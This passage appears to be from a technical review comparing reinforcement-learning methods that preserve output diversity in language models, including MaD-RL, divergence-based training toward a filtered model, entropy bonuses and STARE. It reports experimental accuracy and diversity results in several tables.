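MaD-RL, from Kulkarni and colleagues at Meta, lets the developer choose the mixture of outputs. A classifier sorts samples into fixed categories. In the simplest version, each sample's extra reward is its category's target share minus that category's actual share of the group. If the target is half A and half B, and a group has six A samples and two B samples, each A sample gets −0.25 and each B sample gets +0.25. When the target is even, this is the same rule as in GAPO (Anschel and colleagues, 2025).

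Kulkarni and colleagues compare this squared-error version with versions based on forward KL, reverse KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 0.69 nats. The versions differ mainly in how strongly they reward rare categories. If a category should make up 20% of outputs but appears once in a group of 16, the squared-error reward is 0.14 and the forward KL reward is 2.2. When the target is even across categories and every output is correct, the forward KL version gives the same advantages as IPS-GRPO with its floor removed.

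The experiments started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which by default solved almost every mathematics problem in English and wrote almost every program in Python. The researchers first fine-tuned it on correct solutions in five natural languages or five programming languages, until it used all five nearly equally. They then trained some copies only for correctness and others with MaD-RL as well. All runs lasted 1,200 steps and used a KL penalty weight of 0.04, and the prompts never mentioned a language.

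| Problems | Where correctness-only training drifted | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, MaD-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Chinese | 86.7% | 80.2–84.0% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | Spanish | 46.7% | 38.1–45.4% |
| CodeContests (programming) | Python | 37.9% | 31.7–35.2% |

In the baseline, the checker gave the same reward to a correct solution in any language, and the KL penalty favoured the even mixture from which training began. With a small penalty, the optimal policy is close to the filtered model, which would use each language in proportion to its starting share times its success rate. On GSM8K, the starting model was right 60.5% of the time in Hindi. Even if it had been right 85% of the time in Chinese, the filtered model would use Chinese only about 1.4 times as often as Hindi. Differences in accuracy can explain a moderate tilt, but a policy that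 answers mostly in Chinese isn't optimal. Much of the collapse must therefore have come from the updates or from the difficulty of keeping languages separate within one network. The model's old habit of using English is also an unlikely cause, since the mathematics runs didn't return to English.

MaD-RL largely prevented the drift. With an even target, its median distance from the target was below 0.005 nats on GSM8K and below 0.008 on MATH, and every run came closer to the target than the best correctness-only run did. A harder target excluded two languages and split the outputs equally among the other three. The reverse KL version came closest to it on all three sets of problems. On the programming problems, its distance was 0.006 nats, compared with 0.095 for the squared-error version.

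Accuracy was 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points lower than with correctness-only training, though most runs were still more accurate than the starting model. Part of this loss comes from the target. The starting model solved 46.5% of the programming problems it attempted in C++ but 15.1% of those in Go, so a policy that must use Go more often will fail more often. Each policy chose which language to use for each problem, so the experiment can't separate this effect from a change in skill.

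How MaD-RL combines its rewards may further reduce correctness. The main version averages the correctness reward with a reward for matching the target, which has a weight between 10% and 45%. With the 45% weight, the forward KL reward and the six-to-two split with an even target, a correct A sample gets 0.55 − 0.15 = 0.40, and a wrong B sample gets 0.45. A wrong answer in the rare language can therefore get a higher reward than a correct one in the common language. A second version avoids this problem by applying the target-matching reward only to correct outputs, but neither version matched the target better on every task.

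In a separate experiment, Kulkarni and colleagues asked a model for one of five things, such as one of the oceans, and rewarded an even spread across the five. At most 4% of answers to new questions fell outside the five options when the prompt listed them, compared with 10% to 24% when it didn't. Without the list, the forward KL version, which matched the target most closely, was among those with the most invalid answers. A reward for varied answers can lead a model to produce invalid ones when it can't reliably identify the valid alternatives.

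Neither IPS-GRPO nor MaD-RL can directly reward a category that is missing from the group of samples. A language with a 2% share is absent from 72% of groups of 16. If all samples in a group use the same language, they get the same extra reward, and subtracting the average removes it. Some MaD-RL runs lost a requested language almost completely, despite starting with all five. The fine-tuning stage is therefore part of the method. Without it, the policy would rarely have produced the other languages, and training would have had little to reinforce.

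### Training toward the filtered model

Another approach is to train directly toward the filtered model, which keeps the reference model's own mixture of correct outputs, whereas the previous methods aim for an even spread or a chosen mixture. Reverse KL can't measure the distance to this target, but forward KL can, as Dymetman notes, and so can many divergences between the two. Kruszewski and colleagues (2026), including Dymetman, train with a family of such divergences, set by a parameter α. When α is near 1, errors dominate the measure and training favours accuracy. When α is further from 1, the proportions among correct outputs matter more.

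The table illustrates the trade-off with Dymetman's five-output problem, comparing the reference model with two of his candidates. The squared Hellinger distance is one minus the sum of √(πp) over all outputs, where p is the filtered model. It lies midway between the two directions of KL. Lower values are better in both columns.

| Policy | Correct | Forward KL from the filtered model | Squared Hellinger distance |
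|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Varied | 93% | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Narrow (one output 88% of the time) | 98% | 0.91 | 0.19 |

Expected reward ranks the narrow policy first. Both divergences rank the varied policy well above it, which is the purpose of the method. But forward KL also ranks the untrained reference model above the narrow policy, although the reference model is wrong half the time. This is because forward KL penalizes a policy heavily for giving a correct output too little probability and only mildly for producing wrong outputs. The midpoint measure ranks the reference model last.

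This leniency explains why forward KL kept variety but reached only 39% accuracy in Dymetman's experiment with 27 sequences. A policy that can match the filtered model exactly doesn't have to trade accuracy for coverage, because every divergence is zero at that match. The more limited the policy, the more α affects the balance between the two.

Forward KL is simple to implement. The developer samples from the reference model, discards the wrong outputs and fine-tunes on the rest. GX-Chen and colleagues note that existing methods for training on filtered samples can be understood as using forward KL. Sampling is the most compute-intensive step. If the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time, each training example takes 100 samples on average. The target contains only solutions the reference model can already produce, so this approach preserves rare solutions without making them more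 common relative to other correct ones.

### More random tokens

An entropy bonus adds the policy's token entropy, multiplied by a weight, to the objective. It is easy to implement because it needs no categories or threshold, but for the same reason it doesn't distinguish useful alternatives from useless ones.

Suppose the policy gives the best next token a probability of 99%. If the remaining 1% goes to one sensible alternative, the entropy is 0.056 nats. If it is scattered over 10,000 irrelevant words, the entropy is 0.148 nats, so an entropy bonus is more than twice as large. A policy that scattered 1% this way at every position would include at least one irrelevant word in 87% of its 200-token outputs. The reward for correctness discourages these words only to the extent that they make the answer wrong.

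Asymmetric clipping, introduced with DAPO in 2025, raises PPO's limit on probability increases from 20% to 28% and leaves the limit on decreases at 20%. For an unlikely token with a probability of 0.10, the objective then rewards increases up to 0.128 instead of 0.12. Xu and colleagues found that reinforcing the tokens stopped by the upper limit would tend to raise entropy. Luo and colleagues point out that the change has almost no effect if the policy is updated only once per batch, because probabilities then never reach the limit.

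Xu and colleagues compared these methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Method | Average accuracy on six tests | AIME 2024, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, eight updates per batch | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| The same with an entropy bonus | 47.8% | 50.1% |
| The same with a higher upper limit | 49.8% | 57.7% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 50.1% | 61.3% |
| OPEFO, one update per batch | 52.4% | 62.4% |

The entropy bonus improved average accuracy but reduced pass@32 on all four tests with reported pass@32 results. If randomness per token produced useful variety, the bonus should have helped most when the model had 32 attempts. After about 400 steps, the model's entropy rose out of control and its responses became much longer. GRPO with one update per batch had almost no token entropy left, yet it did better than the bonus on both average accuracy and pass@32.

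The 9.7-point drop on AIME 2024 corresponds to only about three problems. With the bonus, the reported pass@16 (43.9%) is lower than the pass@8 (46.9%), which is impossible if both come from the same samples. The exact size of the loss is therefore doubtful, but the other three tests also show a loss.

Controlling individual tokens gives better results. OPEFO balances the updates that raise and lower entropy, and scored 2.3 points higher than GRPO with the same number of updates per batch. Luo and colleagues' STARE multiplies the advantage of the most surprising 10% of tokens in successful outputs by 1.1, but only while average entropy is below a target of 0.3 nats. Because it strengthens tokens that occurred in correct solutions, it is less likely than a general bonus to promote irrelevant words. On a 32-billion-parameter model, the strengthened tokens included "but", "instead" and "verification".

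In a run of 5,000 steps on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary training stopped improving on AIME after about 1,000 steps, while STARE continued to improve and had a higher pass@32 throughout. Its average accuracy on six tests was 54.4%, compared with 49.1% for a version of GRPO trained on the same data. STARE needs the target, because without it even a multiplier of 1.05 made entropy grow steadily, and a multiplier of 2 made it diverge. These results show that keeping some uncertainty can help a policy keep learning. They are weaker evidence about whether its correct solutions use different strategies, which Luo and colleagues didn't measure.

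### Asking for variety at the time of use

Raising the sampling temperature requires no extra training, but it has the same weakness as the entropy bonus. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds between any two tokens, which exactly undoes a doubling of the logits. The policy then uses harmless synonyms more evenly, but tokens that ruin the output also become more likely again. Like the entropy bonus, temperature can't be used to set a target mixture, and raising it did not restore the missing answers in text-davinci-002.

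In verbalized sampling, a prompting method from Zhang and colleagues, the user asks the model to write several answers in one output, with a probability for each. The user or a program then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A model that tells the same joke every time it is asked for one has to include others when asked for a list of five. Like training a model to say "Probably", this method expresses the distribution in the text of a single output.

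The method works with already trained models, but each request takes more tokens, and the stated probabilities need not match people's tastes or the frequencies in human writing. It also requires the model to retain the alternatives. Dierking and colleagues found that one-sided training can weaken a model's ability to give the other side even when a prompt asks for it.

### What the remedies require

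| Method | What the developer must supply | Accuracy compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| MARA | A threshold for "good" | About the same on the 1-or-2 task, with better scores on creative questions |
| IPS-GRPO | A rule for when two outputs count as the same, and groups of at least about eight | No separate figure for HypoSpace |
| MaD-RL | Categories, target shares and a starting model that uses every category | 1.2 to 8.5 points lower |
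| Forward KL toward the filtered model | Correct samples from the reference model | Much lower in Dymetman's small experiment |
| Entropy bonus | A weight | 2.3 points higher, but lower with 32 attempts |
| STARE | A target entropy | 3.4 to 5.9 points higher |

The comparisons come from different models and tasks, so readers can't use the last column to rank the methods. MARA and IPS-GRPO share one task, in which a chemical language model writes molecules as text and earns a reward for predicted binding strength, ease of synthesis and similar properties. Both groups of researchers counted the unique molecules that scored above a reward threshold and used the REINVENT algorithm as their baseline. The ALL-AMIDE version of the task allows only certain kinds of chemical reaction.

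| Task and threshold | REINVENT → MARA | REINVENT → IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, 0.80 | 6,569 → 6,834 | 5,695 → 7,371 |
| SYNTH, 0.85 | 1,614 → 1,796 | 418 → 1,580 |
| ALL-AMIDE, 0.80 | 5,433 → 5,635 | 1 → 1,478 |
| ALL-AMIDE, 0.85 | 1,098 → 1,235 | 0 → 20 |

IPS-GRPO seems to bring far larger gains, but the baseline results differ so much that the set-ups must have differed too. In GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments on ALL-AMIDE, REINVENT needed about 1,400 evaluations to find its first 100 good molecules. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, it found one good molecule in 5,000 evaluations. In three of the four rows, the baseline in the MARA experiments found more molecules than IPS-GRPO did. More unique molecules also don't necessarily mean more kinds of molecule. At the lower SYNTH threshold, REINVENT found 67 structurally distinct groups and MARA found 59, though the runs varied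 enough that this difference may be chance.

The methods' requirements matter more for choosing between them. MaD-RL controls the mixture directly when a developer can list the alternatives, as with languages. Accuracy falls partly because the developer is asking for languages in which the model is weaker. IPS-GRPO is the better fit when nobody can list the answers in advance but a program can recognise equivalent ones. For stories and advice, there is neither a list of alternatives nor a reliable test of whether two outputs are equivalent. Conditioning on a rater's identity can add variety there if people's tastes differ. The action-conditioned baseline can stop a policy from concentrating fully on one output, but it also keeps a fixed share of bad outputs. A developer who wants twenty different plots still needs some way to judge whether two plots are the same.
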